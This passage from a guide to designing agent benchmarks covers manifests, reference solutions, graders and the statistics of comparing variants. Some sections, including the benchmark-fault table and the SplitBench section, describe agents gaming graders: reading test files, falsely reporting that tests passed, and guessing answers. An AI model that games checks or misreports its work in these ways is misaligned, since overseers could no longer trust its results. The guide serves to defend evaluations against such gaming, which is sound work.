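A language model proposes each change, and a coding agent then writes the data structures, tools and tests. The researchers started from one shop with 51 tools and applied the three changes in this order along 50 paths, which produced 200 versions with 384 different tools. The generated tests had a pass rate of 90.83%. The researchers attributed 39 of the 54 failures to faulty tests and the other 15 to minor problems, such as missing checks on invalid input.

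These tests check whether each new version works, but not whether the rest of the environment stayed the same. ProEvolve also generates new tasks for every version. On one path, GPT-5 satisfied 56.4% of the requests in the original shop, 77.1% after completion and saturation, and 45.4% after deprecation. The removed tools may have caused the final drop, but the last set of tasks may also have been harder.

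For a controlled comparison, a tester could run the same tasks in two versions, choosing tasks that use only the parts both versions share. A graph can also expose a hidden dependency before anyone builds a variant. In a graph of the warehouse, for example, an arrow from the batch host's token to the orders API's notice would show that variant A depends on the batch host.

### The warehouse manifest

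The manifest should cover everything an agent could reasonably observe. The tester records some of it from outside, such as the image digests. A script records the rest from inside the agent's container, using the agent's own accounts, much like the script Zeng and colleagues use to measure size. Because this script logs in and opens files, the tester runs it in a spare copy of each variant and then discards the copy.

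| Manifest entry | Variant H | Variant S |
|---|---|---|
| Image digest of every container | Recorded value | Same |
| Hash, size, owner, permissions and time of each price list | 20 records | Same |
| Hashes of the job, its settings and the other wiki pages | Recorded values | Same |
| Hash of last night's orders | 120 orders | Same |
| Names, descriptions and schemas of the agent's tools | Full text and hash | Same |
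| Model, harness and their settings | Recorded versions | Same |
| Clock at the start | 22 September 2026, 09:00 | Same |
| Machine names, addresses and network rules | `.internal` names, no outside network | Same |
| Accounts and permissions | `ops` and the token's permissions | Same |
| Processes, environment variables and shell history | Recorded lists | Same |
| Text shown after an SSH login | None | Same |
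| Instruction | Full text and hash | Same |
| Notice on the wiki | "The current price list is pl-07.csv." | "The loading dock reopens on Tuesday." |
| Notice on the file share | "The loading dock reopens on Tuesday." | Same |
| Notice in the orders API | "The loading dock reopens on Tuesday." | Same |
| Notice on the batch host | "The loading dock reopens on Tuesday." | "The current price list is pl-07.csv." |

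H and S should differ in exactly two entries, the notices on the wiki and the batch host, where the fact and the filler swap places. The manifest leaves out the wiki's search results because they depend on the page text and would repeat the same difference.

Before comparing H with S, the tester should build H twice and compare the copies. Some values change with every build, such as process numbers, session cookies and the orders API's random token. The comparison can ignore these values, but nothing more. If it skips the token's whole record, it will miss a difference in the token's permissions.

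The tester then writes down the two expected differences and has the program compare H with S. An extra or missing difference stops the build. For example, if the wiki and the batch host both had the filler, the variants would match, but the agent could not find the answer in either.

### Tracing a third difference

Suppose the comparison of H and S finds three differences:

| Entry | Variant H | Variant S |
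|---|---|---|
| Notice on the wiki | Price list | Loading dock |
| Notice on the batch host | Loading dock | Price list |
| Text shown after an SSH login | None | "Last login: Tue Sep 22 08:57" |

The image digests match, so the third difference must have appeared after the containers started. At 08:57, the health check logged in to the batch host in both variants. The setup script should then have cleared the record of that login, as it did in H.

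In the configuration file, the tester finds an extra line under S, `setup: setup-s.sh`. A week earlier, they had copied the setup script to add a debugging message for this variant. Later they added the command that clears the login record, but only to the general script. S's setting overrode the general one, so S kept running the old copy.

The solution is to delete the line from S, rebuild both variants and compare them again. Clearing the record by hand in S would make the manifests match once, but the next build would have the same fault.

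The difference is small, but it affects only S, so the tester could mistake its consequences for an effect of the remote shell.

### Checking each trial and starting afresh

A manifest describes one copy of a variant, and a later copy can still go wrong. For instance, the wiki's loader might fail in one trial out of 50. Before each trial, the setup script should read all four notices, confirm that the fact is in the right place, and then clear its traces.

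After the trial, the tester checks the logs and transcript to see which notices the agent received. If the notice was missing because of a fault, the trial is invalid and the tester should repeat it. The trial counts if the notice was there but the agent never opened it. An agent may skip the notice in S because it has trouble with SSH, and removing such trials would hide the effect the test is meant to measure.

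The check also needs a test. The tester can put the filler in all four services and run the check, which should fail. If it passes, it will pass whatever the services contain.

Each trial needs new containers and new stored data, so that no agent starts with the previous agent's corrections already in place. Naik and colleagues can keep one tool server running for a whole subject area because their agents only look things up, but the warehouse agent changes what it finds.

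The tester should save the manifest's hash with each result. If somebody changes the base specification during the experiment, the hashes will separate the earlier trials from the later ones.

### A registered study with a faulty script

Even a carefully planned study needs these checks. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) tested whether a page of rules in a code repository changes what coding agents do. Dhuri preregistered the study by depositing the hypotheses, hidden tests and analysis code in a public archive before the main run in October 2026. Preregistration prevents a researcher from choosing the hypotheses after seeing the results.

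The study compared three conditions: no file, a 278-word rules file, and a 280-word neutral file with no checkable rules. The neutral file served the same purpose as the filler notices in the warehouse.

Part of the study examined whether agents stay within set limits. In three of its four groups of tests, the agents used a mock web service, and a filter could block and record forbidden requests. The script that started the trials did not follow the plan for this filter:

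| Condition | Planned trials | Trials that ran |
|---|---|---|
| No file | Once without the filter and once with it | Only with the filter |
| Rules file | Once without the filter and once with it | Only with the filter |
| Neutral file | Without the filter | Without the filter |

The rules-file and neutral-file conditions therefore differed in both the file and the filter. The first two conditions both had the filter, so their rates of successful forbidden requests were zero regardless of the file's effect. In one test repository, the filter also removed text from the service's reply that was supposed to be part of the test. A manipulation check would have shown that six trials ran without this text, while the three neutral-file trials received it.

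Dhuri had noted on three days before the run that the script matched the registration, but had not reread the part about the filter. Dhuri found the error in the filter's logs on 12 November, more than two weeks after the run. A manifest with an entry for the filter would have shown the difference before the first trial.

It would also have shown other faults. In three trials, the agent listed the running processes. Two of the lists included the command that had started the experiment, with the names of its test groups and conditions, and the third included the filter. None showed the condition of the current trial, but an agent that saw the command could have ruled out the neutral file by comparing the command with its task. The harness had also left access keys for four AI providers in every agent's environment. Codex CLI ran with the model gpt-6.1-sol instead of the registered gpt-5.6-sol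 because the command did not specify a model.

One of the study's own measurements also failed. A program meant to detect whether Codex CLI had read the rules file gave a positive result for every step, including 36 steps with no rules file. Dhuri noticed this and left the measurement out.

The filter affected only the tests with the web service, so several other comparisons remained valid:

| Question | Was the comparison valid? | Result |
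|---|---|---|
| Do the rules affect ordinary coding? | Yes | Codex CLI passed 99.0% of the hidden tests without a file and 67.7% with the rules; the other three agents changed by less than 2.5 points |
| Does the file cost more to use? | Yes | It added $0.03 to an average of $0.775 per repository for Claude Code, and the neutral file cost about the same |
| Do the rules prevent bugs? | Yes | No answer, because there were no real bugs of the types examined in any condition |
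| Do the rules affect the use of an untrusted package? | Yes, because these tests had no filter | No answer, because there were only 15 trials per condition and the plan required 20 |
| Do the rules keep agents within the limits of the web service? | No | No answer |

Codex CLI passed every hidden test with the neutral file, so the rules caused the loss, not the extra page to read. One rule required a unique key with any request that a program might repeat. Codex CLI applied it to requests where the task had not mentioned a key, and the hidden tests sent those requests without one.

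Dhuri acknowledges that this was a defensible reading of the rule. The file also told the agent to do exactly what the task asked, and the hidden tests were consistent with that instruction. The agent's success rate therefore fell partly because the rules conflicted with the tests. The drop came from six of 12 small repositories, with one run in each condition, so it shows that a rules file can cause such a failure but is weak evidence of how often this happens.

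## Proving each variant solvable and grading the result

Matching manifests show that two variants differ only in their notices, but not that an agent can solve either one or that the grader will pass a correct solution. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) sets a requirement for each. Task validity means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability the task targets, which rules out impossible tasks and tasks with shortcuts. Outcome validity means that the grader passes a trial if and only if the agent succeeded.

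Zhu and colleagues applied their Agentic Benchmark Checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven broke task validity, seven broke outcome validity, and none met every criterion for reporting results. Some of the faults had large effects:

| Benchmark | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | 38% of the tasks are impossible on purpose, and leaving the data unchanged counts as success | An agent that does nothing passes 38% |
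| OSWorld, Chrome tasks | Websites changed after the release, which broke 13 of 46 tasks | One agent's score was 28 points too low |
| KernelBench | The tests vary the numbers in the input but not its shape or memory layout | Scores were about 31 points too high |
| WebArena | Text matching ignores extra content, and nobody had checked the model judge's accuracy | Scores were 1.4% to 5.2% too high |
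| SWE-Lancer | Agents can reach the test files | An agent could score 100% without solving a task |

On the airline tasks, the agent that does nothing beats one based on GPT-4o, which completes 35%.

Newer benchmarks have similar problems. *Veritas* (2026), a paper on generating graders, tested official graders on solutions they were suspected of misgrading. In Agents' Last Exam, the graders for 27 of 82 tasks accepted a wrong solution or rejected a correct one. In DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, the graders for 36 of 106 tasks gave full marks to the reference solution with one piece missing.

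For a comparison between variants, it matters whether the grader makes the same mistakes in both. Let *p* be the true success rate, *f* the share of failures that the grader wrongly passes and *g* the share of successes that it wrongly fails. The recorded success rate is then:

*p* × (1 − *g*) + (1 − *p*) × *f*

If *f* and *g* are the same in both variants, the recorded Δ is the true Δ multiplied by (1 − *f* − *g*). With *f* at 5% and *g* at 10%, a true difference of −15 points is recorded as −12.75. Unequal error rates do more harm because they can create a difference where none exists. If agents succeed 80% of the time in both H and S, but the grader wrongly fails a tenth of the correct work in S, the recorded rates are 80% and 72%, and SSH appears to lower success by 8 points.

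### Solving every variant before the first trial

The most direct way to show that a variant is solvable is to run its reference solution. Inspect Cyber's *Configuration Validation* describes how to do this with the function `verify_solutions`. The tester adds a variant that contains a solution script, and the function runs the script without calling a model, then scores the result with the ordinary grader. Any score below the maximum suggests a fault in the configuration.

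The manual describes how a change in Kali Linux, a version of Linux for security testing, once made many evaluations that used it impossible to solve. The tasks themselves had not changed, so a tester could easily have blamed the agents for the failures. Developers who ran their solutions automatically after every change would have found the problem before starting the full set of evaluations. Fixed image digests keep such changes out until the tester chooses to update, and testers should rerun the solutions after each update.

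The script should use only what the agent is given, as Inspect Cyber also advises. A warehouse script that hard-codes the name `pl-07.csv` would pass even if the notice were missing from all four services. The reference solution therefore logs in as `ops`, reads every notice and extracts the file name from the one that contains it. It then edits the settings, runs the job, reads the total and posts it with the token from the batch host. The same script works in H, F, A and S, and the tester runs it in each.

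A solution script finishes in seconds and has no context window to fill, so its success does not show that the agent's time and context limits are reasonable. The tester can also have the agent run the script through its usual tools, which would show whether the harness can keep an SSH connection open. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), an audit of Terminal-Bench, checks whether reference solutions and agents' attempts reach the memory or disk limit.

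The grader also needs attempts that it should reject. Ding and colleagues do this in FDE-Bench, whose 136 tasks ask an agent to write the configuration that turns application code into running services. The reference solution has to pass before they release a task, and three attempts that require no understanding have to fail:

- submitting the files unchanged
- copying the specification mechanically into configuration files
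- starting a minimal server that merely answers at the right port

For 132 of the tasks, there is also a record of a second, differently built solution passing. This makes it less likely that the grader accepts only the method its author had in mind. The seven models tested solved between 52.9% and 75.0% of the tasks. Ten tasks were not solved by any of the models, but the reference solutions show that these are possible.

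A solution check can fail because the reference solution is broken, even when the task is solvable. One reference solution in FDE-Bench lost a setting that its server needed, so the researchers removed the task from their results. After they repaired the solution and restored the task, six of the seven models solved it.

### Comparing the state before and after

A grader that checks the final state accepts any route to the correct result. Agent-Diff (Pysklo et al.) uses this method for 224 tasks across four replicated services. The test program copies every table in the service's database before and after the agent runs, then lists the rows that the agent added, deleted or changed.

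A set of assertions describes the changes that should be on this list. Each assertion specifies the kind of change, the table, the required values and the number of matching rows. In one task on the replica of Box, a file-management service, the agent must delete a misfiled copy of a document and add a tag to the correctly filed copy. One assertion requires the deletion and another the tag.

Every other change counts as a side effect, except changes to fields the researchers chose to ignore, such as the time of the last update. A single side effect reduces the task's score to zero. For example, an agent that satisfies eight of ten assertions but also deletes an unrelated file scores 0 instead of 8.

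Agent-Diff reports two results. The pass rate is the share of tasks in which all assertions hold and there are no side effects. The score gives partial credit:

Score = 100 × Σ [*c*(*t*) × *k*(*t*)] / Σ *m*(*t*)

Here *m*(*t*) is the number of assertions in task *t* and *k*(*t*) is the number that hold. The factor *c*(*t*) is 1 if the agent caused no side effects and 0 otherwise.

Without API documentation, the nine models scored between 38.0 (Llama 4 Scout) and 88.1 (DeepSeek V3.2), with pass rates from 29% to 76%. The two measures can rank models differently. Grok 4.1 Fast scored higher than Gemini 3 Flash (74.9 versus 73.8) but passed fewer tasks (52% versus 67%). The choice of measure also affects comparisons between conditions. Documentation for the relevant service raised the average pass rate by 7.0 points but the average score by only 2.4 points, and the rise in score could be chance.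 A tester should therefore choose the measure before the first trial. The pass rate matches the definition of Δ used for the warehouse.

In the Box results, documentation added 19.0 points on tasks that used the Hub API, which Box introduced after most of the models' training data ended, but only 3.4 points on the other tasks. Pysklo and colleagues warn that tasks built on well-known APIs may measure what a model remembers instead of its ability to use an unfamiliar tool.

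Treating every unexplained change as a failure is strict, because a harmless extra note fails the run just as a deleted customer record does. A tester could instead list the forbidden changes, but cannot foresee them all. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) makes this point about scoring rubrics and recommends a separate search of each transcript for unrequested actions. When the tester controls the databases, comparing all stored state is more reliable because it also finds changes nobody thought to look for.

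### Exact answers, action logs and model judges

Other ways of grading are easier to set up, but each can make mistakes that a comparison of states avoids. In the warehouse they would work like this:

| Method | What it checks | Wrong work it could pass | Correct work it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact answer | The closing message contains "€51,750" | The agent never posted the total | The message gives the total as "51.750 EUR" |
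| Action log | The agent sent the expected commands and requests | The API refused the request | The agent used a different command |
| Model judge | A language model reads the transcript and decides | The agent describes work it didn't do | The agent describes its work in an unexpected way |
| Final state | The stored files and records are correct | The agent guessed the price list | The agent left a valid result that the tester had not foreseen |

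Exact-match grading suits tasks that ask for a fact in a specified format, but when a task requires the agent to change something, it doesn't check the change.

An action log records attempts, and many attempts fail. In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026), the business platforms refused 31% of a terminal agent's attempts to change data. A grader that counted requests would have counted those changes as made. Zhu and colleagues found a similar error in CVE-Bench, a security benchmark, where one check treated a command's presence in a database log as proof that it had run, which raised the measured success rate by 32.5 points. A log is still useful for finding changes that the agent made and later reversed, since the final state doesn't show them.

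Model judges can give inconsistent verdicts. *Veritas* tested the judge in MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tool use, on 500 tasks. In 72 of them the judge changed its verdict on identical input, and in 47 it rejected a correct paraphrase. A judge that reads the transcript also sees whether the agent used the wiki or SSH, so it may grade one variant more strictly than the other.

The methods can also be combined. *CFAgentBench* (2026), a construction finance benchmark, mainly compares states in about 90% of its tasks. It also checks written replies for required facts and inspects the tool call when the state alone does not show what the agent intended. A model judge scores only the quality of written replies. The warehouse needs no judge because everything the agent must achieve is in a file or a database.

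### Requirements that the task never stated

Even a precise grader is unfair if it fails an agent for not meeting a requirement that the instruction never mentioned. The result then measures whether the agent guessed the requirement. *Benchmarks as Software* calls this an instruction–verification mismatch.

Ding and colleagues found 63 unstated requirements in the first version of FDE-Bench. In 29 of them, the grader required a service to stay healthy for a fixed period, which they then added to the specification. In another 28, the grader required a single program to provide the service, and a more flexible check removed 27 of these. Seven unstated requirements remain, but they did not affect any reported result.

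Another omission may have affected models unequally. The description of one task did not mention that the grader would download the finished image from a registry. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 failed at this step in separate trials, while the other six models got past it. With so few attempts, the difference could be chance.

A specification can also reveal too much. An audit of early FDE-Bench specifications found that they contained 58 of the 61 constants in the hidden checks. A program that copied the specification solved the pilot tasks, so the researchers discarded those results. Each specification now has a list of the only constants that may appear in both the hidden checks and the text the agent sees. For example, the list can include the port a customer will use, while the test data stays hidden. This rule prevents leaks but cannot find unstated requirements, so the benchmark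 needs both audits.

### Keeping the grader out of the agent's reach

An agent that can change the tests, or the programs they depend on, may pass without solving the task. Running the grader in a separate container is not always enough, because many graders have to run the agent's code, which can affect whatever runs beside it.

Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Grades the Agent?*, address this with privilege separation, a principle from computer security that gives each part of a system only the access it needs. Their framework, SplitBench, keeps three activities apart:

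1. The agent works in its own environment. When it stops, SplitBench copies the files it changed.
2. A new environment runs the copied work on test inputs and returns the outputs. It does not contain the expected answers.
3. A trusted program outside both environments compares the outputs with the expected answers and decides the verdict.

In one task, the agent must add a feature to a small programming language so that `"abcdef"[::2]` produces `ace`. The test environment receives the expression and returns a value, but only the trusted program has the answer `ace`, so a false report that all tests passed has no effect.

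Houlamy and colleagues converted 180 of 202 tasks from Terminal-Bench and DeepSWE. When SplitBench and the original graders judged the same files, they agreed in 98.7% of 1,374 comparisons. The researchers then asked agents to pass without solving the task. Of 307 completed attempts, 64 passed, none through a flaw in SplitBench. Separation protects the verdict from interference but does not correct weak tests in the original tasks, which accounted for 47 of these passes across 34 tasks.

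SplitBench cannot yet grade a task whose result is a running service. The warehouse runs four services, but its results are files and database rows, which a grader can read without running anything the agent could have altered. After the agent stops, the test program pauses the containers and copies their storage to the tester's machine. The grader runs there, and the correct total never enters the containers.

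### The warehouse grader

The grader compares these copies with others from the start of the trial. A trial passes only if all of the following hold:

- The settings file names `pl-07.csv`, and its other lines are unchanged.
- The job's latest run used that list and produced €51,750.
- The orders API received one new total, €51,750, and its 120 orders are unchanged.
- The rest of the stored state is the same as before.

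Ordinary work changes sessions, access logs, login times, shell history and temporary files, so the grader ignores those changes. It also ignores an exact backup of the original settings, because a careful agent may well make one. Since the grader rejects repeated posts and any other changes, the instruction in every variant has to include "Post the total once and change nothing else."

The tester then runs scripts with known results through the grader:

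| Attempt | Correct verdict |
|---|---|
| The reference solution | Pass |
| The same work, but with `price_list=pl-07.csv` written without spaces, which the job also accepts | Pass |
| No action | Fail |
| €51,750 posted without correcting the settings | Fail |
| The reference solution, followed by deleting another job | Fail |
| Each of the 20 price lists, tried in its own fresh copy | One pass and 19 fails |

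The verdicts should be the same in all four variants.

The last row also gives the guess rate. An agent that ignores the notices and picks one of the 20 lists at random succeeds 5% of the time, or slightly more often if it rules out `pl-13.csv`. A lucky guess produces the correct final state, so the grader scores it the same as real success. Suppose agents find the name in 80% of trials in H and 65% in S, always complete the task when they find it, and guess when they don't. Guessing then raises their success rates to 81% and 66.75%, which reduces the difference from 15 percentage points to 14.25. With only two lists, the difference would be 7.5 points.

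The guess rate stays this low only if the agent cannot tell whether its guess was right. If the API rejected incorrect totals, an agent could try one list after another and would have a 50% chance of success after ten lists and certain success after 20. The API must therefore give the same reply to every correctly formatted total, right or wrong, and the job must run without a warning whichever list it uses.

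## Running enough trials to measure the difference

The same bundle can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, even if the environment is unchanged. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on workflows that cross several business applications, ran models three times on an expense-reimbursement task. Qwen scored 0.80 on the first run and 0.10 on the third, while Gemini scored 0.10 on the first and 0.70 on the third. A tester who ran each model only once could have picked either as the better one.

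### Why identical trials give different results

Much of the variation comes from the model itself, which draws each token at random from a set of probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks an unlikely token. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested 12 combinations of model, harness and temperature ten times each on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software faults. The gap between a combination's best and worst runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points.

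Small differences early in a trial can grow. In one pair of trials, the model wrote the same first 93 tokens and then phrased its next step differently. In one trial it searched a single file and ended with a broken fix, while in the other it searched a whole folder and succeeded. Both ran at temperature 0, where the model should always pick the most likely token, but rounding and the way a server groups requests can still change which token that is.

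Setting the temperature to 0 can also change the agent's ability. For one model and harness, it lowered the average success rate from 31.4% to 20.4%. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because the tester then measures a different agent from the one people will use.

Service timing adds more variation. If the warehouse's wiki is slow in one trial, a request that usually finishes just before the harness's time limit may fail, and the agent may try something else. Computing resources also add variation, because a container that runs out of memory can stop mid-task.

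The model provider's service can also change during a test. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) fixed the agents' versions and the models' names but could not fix the software build, load or routing behind the hosted models. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) mentions informally, without figures, that success rates seem to vary with the time of day, probably because the API slows down when it is busy.

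Finally, even an agent that always did the same thing would get a different score on another set of tasks. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls this variation data noise and the variation between attempts at one task prediction noise. Repeating the same tasks reduces only prediction noise. Wang compared many pairs of models and found that prediction noise was usually larger than data noise, so repeated trials are often worth running.

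### How much computing resources can matter

Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 with the same Claude model and harness under six resource settings. The strictest setting gave each container exactly the processor time and memory recommended for its task and stopped the container if it used more. The loosest setting had no limit.

| Resources | Infrastructure errors | Success compared with the strictest setting |
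|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | |
| Three times that amount | 2.1% | No clear difference |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

Increasing resources to as much as three times the recommended amount mostly prevented crashes in trials that would have failed anyway. Beyond that, agents could use methods that had been impossible with fewer resources. In a statistics task, for example, some models first installed several large packages, which used up the memory under a tight limit. Others wrote the calculation themselves and needed far less memory. The limit therefore affected both how often containers crashed and which approaches worked.

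The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need fewer resources. Increasing memory fivefold raised the success rate by 1.54 percentage points across 227 problems with ten trials each.

In the warehouse, running H on a large server and S on a small one could create a difference that has nothing to do with SSH. Every variant should reserve the same resources for each container and set the same higher limit at which the system stops it. Anthropic recommends a gap between these two values so that a brief rise in memory use does not end a trial. It also suggests treating leaderboard differences below 3 points with scepticism unless the setups are documented and matched.

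### Setting up a paired comparison

So far the warehouse has had only one task. Suppose the tester writes 39 more of the same kind, each with a faulty job and a notice with the correct setting, and builds all 40 in H, F, A and S. The tester can then estimate Δ, the average difference in success between two variants. In a paired design, the tester compares each task in one variant with the same task in another.

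The tester should run each task once in every variant, in random order and on the same machine, before moving on to the next task. Each round of trials should repeat this, with the rounds spread over several days. As with live services, mixing the variants keeps a change in the model provider's service from looking like an effect of SSH.

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran every pairing of agent and model on every machine, but their main comparison of a small and a large model used runs from consecutive days. A change in the hosted service could therefore explain part of the large model's advantage. They consider this unlikely because an earlier test with overlapping runs found a similar advantage.

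The tester should also freeze the versions in the manifest until the last trial ends. If the provider replaces the model before the trials end, the rounds already completed still form a fair comparison, and the tester can analyse them separately from later rounds.

A null test can reveal faults in this procedure. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes one that compares two samples from the same model, so the true difference is zero. The warehouse tester could run H against a second copy of H. A large difference would suggest a problem, such as one copy always running on the slower machine.

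The rules for broken trials also need to be in place before the first result. For the warehouse, they could be:

- Rerun the trial if a service was down at the start, the notice was missing or the model provider's API was unavailable.
- Count the trial as a failure if the agent ran out of time or steps, or used up the memory through its own commands.

A program should apply these rules without seeing the grade, because a tester who reruns only surprising failures will raise the success rate. Removing crashes can also bias the rate. Suppose 480 of 800 trials in S succeed, and 48 of the failures are trials that crashed but would have failed anyway. Discarding those 48 raises the success rate from 60% to 63.8%. The tester should report the number of reruns in each variant and check whether the conclusion changes if every trial that was rerun counts as a failure.

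Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka made a similar check after finding that ten of 312 runs, including the seven with the highest scores, had broken the task's data rules. They reported the main results with all the runs and with each kind of violation removed. Removing both kinds lowered the best score considerably but hardly changed the differences between the averages.

### The standard error of the difference

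The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value because of chance. For each task, the tester subtracts the observed success rate in variant 1 from the one in variant 2. This difference varies for two reasons:

- The factor's true effect differs from task to task. Let τ be the standard deviation of these true differences.
- The tester sees only *K* trials per task in each variant. If the probability of success is *p*, the observed rate has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/*K*.

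The trials in the two variants are separate, so their variances add up. Averaging over *n* independent tasks divides the total by *n*, which gives:

SE = √{[τ² + (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))/*K*] / *n*}

Miller derives a formula of the same form. Now suppose that agents succeed 70% of the time in H and 60% in S, that there are 40 tasks, and that τ is 10 points. If we treat the tasks as equally hard, the two sampling variances are 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 and 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. With five trials per task and variant:

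SE = √[(0.01 + 0.45/5) / 40] = √0.0025 = 0.05, or 5.0 points

The next table applies this to a true difference of −10 points. The interval is the 95% confidence interval for an estimate of exactly −10, and a result is significant if its interval excludes zero.

| Trials per task and variant | Total trials | Standard error | 95% interval | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 10.7 | −31.0 to 11.0 | 15% |
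| 5 | 400 | 5.0 | −19.8 to −0.2 | 52% |
| 20 | 1,600 | 2.9 | −15.6 to −4.4 | 94% |
| Unlimited | | 1.6 | −13.1 to −6.9 | Almost 100% |

With one trial per task, the tester will probably miss the difference, and with five, the chance of finding it is about 50%. Reaching 80%, a common target, takes 11 trials of each task in each variant, or 880 in total.

Running more trials cannot reduce the standard error below 1.6 points, because the 40 tasks may not be typical of all such tasks. Only adding tasks can lower this limit. But if the 40 tasks are the only jobs a company cares about, the tester can leave out τ², and the standard error with 20 trials falls to 2.4 points.

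Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 2-point improvement takes about nine runs of each agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36. These numbers account only for variation between runs, so they apply to the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and don't show whether the improvement would hold on other tasks.

Treating tasks as equally hard usually overstates the noise, since an agent's results vary less on tasks it nearly always passes or fails. If success rates vary between tasks with a standard deviation of 30 points, the standard error with five trials is 4.0 points instead of 5.0. Using a different set of 40 tasks for each variant would raise it to 7.6, so running both variants on the same tasks almost halves the standard error.

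After the trials, the tester can calculate the standard error without estimating each part of the formula, by dividing the standard deviation of the 40 observed differences by √40. Treating all 800 trials in each variant as independent would give 2.4 points instead of 2.9. *evalci* (2026), a program for comparing test results, is designed to prevent this mistake. If five tasks use the same job with different price lists, the tester should also treat them as a group. On one reading test, Miller found that allowing for such groups tripled the standard error.

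The tester needs a small pilot study to plan the number of trials. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that the noise measured on one benchmark may not apply to another. Even a pilot gives only a rough estimate of the noise. Roig (2025), in *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark*, ran most models eight times on the full test and calculated that a standard deviation from eight runs is uncertain by about 27%.

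Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka show how often small comparisons go wrong. They ran three agents with two models, 52 times per pairing, on the single task of improving a program that predicts flight delays. The typical standard deviation between identical runs was larger than the gap between the highest and lowest pairing averages. When they compared two agents on the same model using three runs of each, the weaker agent came out ahead in 28% to 44% of the possible draws. They estimate that telling the agents apart would take between 39 and 113 runs of each, depending on the model. These numbers come from one task with a continuous score, so they are not a general rule for pass-or-fail tests.

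### Six comparisons among four variants

The four warehouse variants form six pairs. Even if all four were equally easy, there would be about a 20% chance that at least one pair would show a significant difference at the usual 5% level. The tester therefore needs a stricter standard when making all six comparisons.

Holm's method starts with the p-value of each comparison, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the true difference were zero. The tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 0.05/6, the next with 0.05/5 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. *evalci* applies the correction to every pair so that users can't choose only the convenient pairs.

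Suppose the success rates are 70% in H, 74% in F, 66% in A and 60% in S, with 20 trials per task and variant and the same τ for every pair:

| Pair | Difference in points | p-value | Holm threshold | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F and S | 14 | Below 0.0001 | 0.0083 | Yes |
| H and S | 10 | 0.0005 | 0.0100 | Yes |
| F and A | 8 | 0.004 | 0.0125 | Yes |
| A and S | 6 | 0.037 | 0.0167 | No |
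| H and F | 4 | 0.14 | Not needed | No |
| H and A | 4 | 0.16 | Not needed | No |

Without the correction, the tester would also have reported a difference between A and S. The correction makes small studies even less likely to detect a real difference. At the strictest threshold, the chance of detecting a true 10-point difference between H and S is 81% with 20 trials but only 26% with five. A tester interested only in H and S can choose that pair in advance and avoid the correction.

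### Average success and success every time

Agents with the same average success rate can differ in reliability. Suppose one bundle always solves 28 of the 40 tasks and never solves the other 12, while another has a 70% chance of solving each task on any attempt. Both average 70%, but the first solves 70% of the tasks on all five of five attempts, and the second only 17%.

This stricter measure is called pass^k, where *k* is the number of attempts. If an agent succeeds in *c* of *m* trials on a task, the estimate for that task is the share of all possible groups of *k* trials that contain only successes:

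C(*c*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*)

Here C(*c*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* trials from *c*. The tester then averages the result over the tasks. A related measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of *k* trials succeeds.

For one bundle, Bjarnason and colleagues found an average success rate of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. If every task had the same 34.4% chance of success, pass^5 would be only 0.5%, so the bundle must be much more reliable on some tasks than on others.

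A factor can lower pass^k much more than it lowers the average success rate. If an agent solves every task 95% of the time in H and 90% in S, the average falls by 5 points, but pass^5 falls from 77% to 59%. Pass^k may matter more to a company that wants an agent to correct jobs unattended every night, while pass@k is more useful if somebody checks the result and can restart the agent.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure consistency separately from success. For each task, they calculate (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the observed success rate, then average the results across tasks. An agent that always succeeds or always fails on a task scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0.

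This measure depends on the number of trials. With a single trial, every agent scores 1. For a task with a true success rate of 70%, the correct value is 0.16, but five trials give 0.33 on average. A tester should therefore compare variants only when they have the same number of trials per task.

### Showing that two variants are equivalent

The difference between H and F was not significant, but this doesn't show that web pages and files are equally easy for the agent. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) explains that a non-significant result can mean that there is no meaningful difference or that the study was too small or noisy to detect one.

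To conclude that two variants are equivalent, the tester must first decide how large a difference would matter. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) recommends fixing this margin in advance, based on the smallest effect of interest. The tester then runs two one-sided tests, one against a difference at each end of the margin. If both reject at the 5% level, the tester can conclude that the variants are equivalent within the margin. This is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies inside the margin.

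Agents did 4 points better in F than in H, with a 90% interval from −0.5 to 8.5. The tester can call the variants equivalent within 10 points but not within 5. A company that would reorganise its files for a 5-point improvement still can't tell from this result whether it should.

Showing equivalence within a narrow margin takes many tasks. Suppose H and F have the same average success rate of 70%, and the tester wants an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 5 points. With 40 tasks, this takes about 250 trials per task and variant, or 20,000 in total. With 160 tasks, it takes 12 per task and variant, or 3,840 in total, because adding tasks also reduces the uncertainty that more trials of the same tasks cannot remove.

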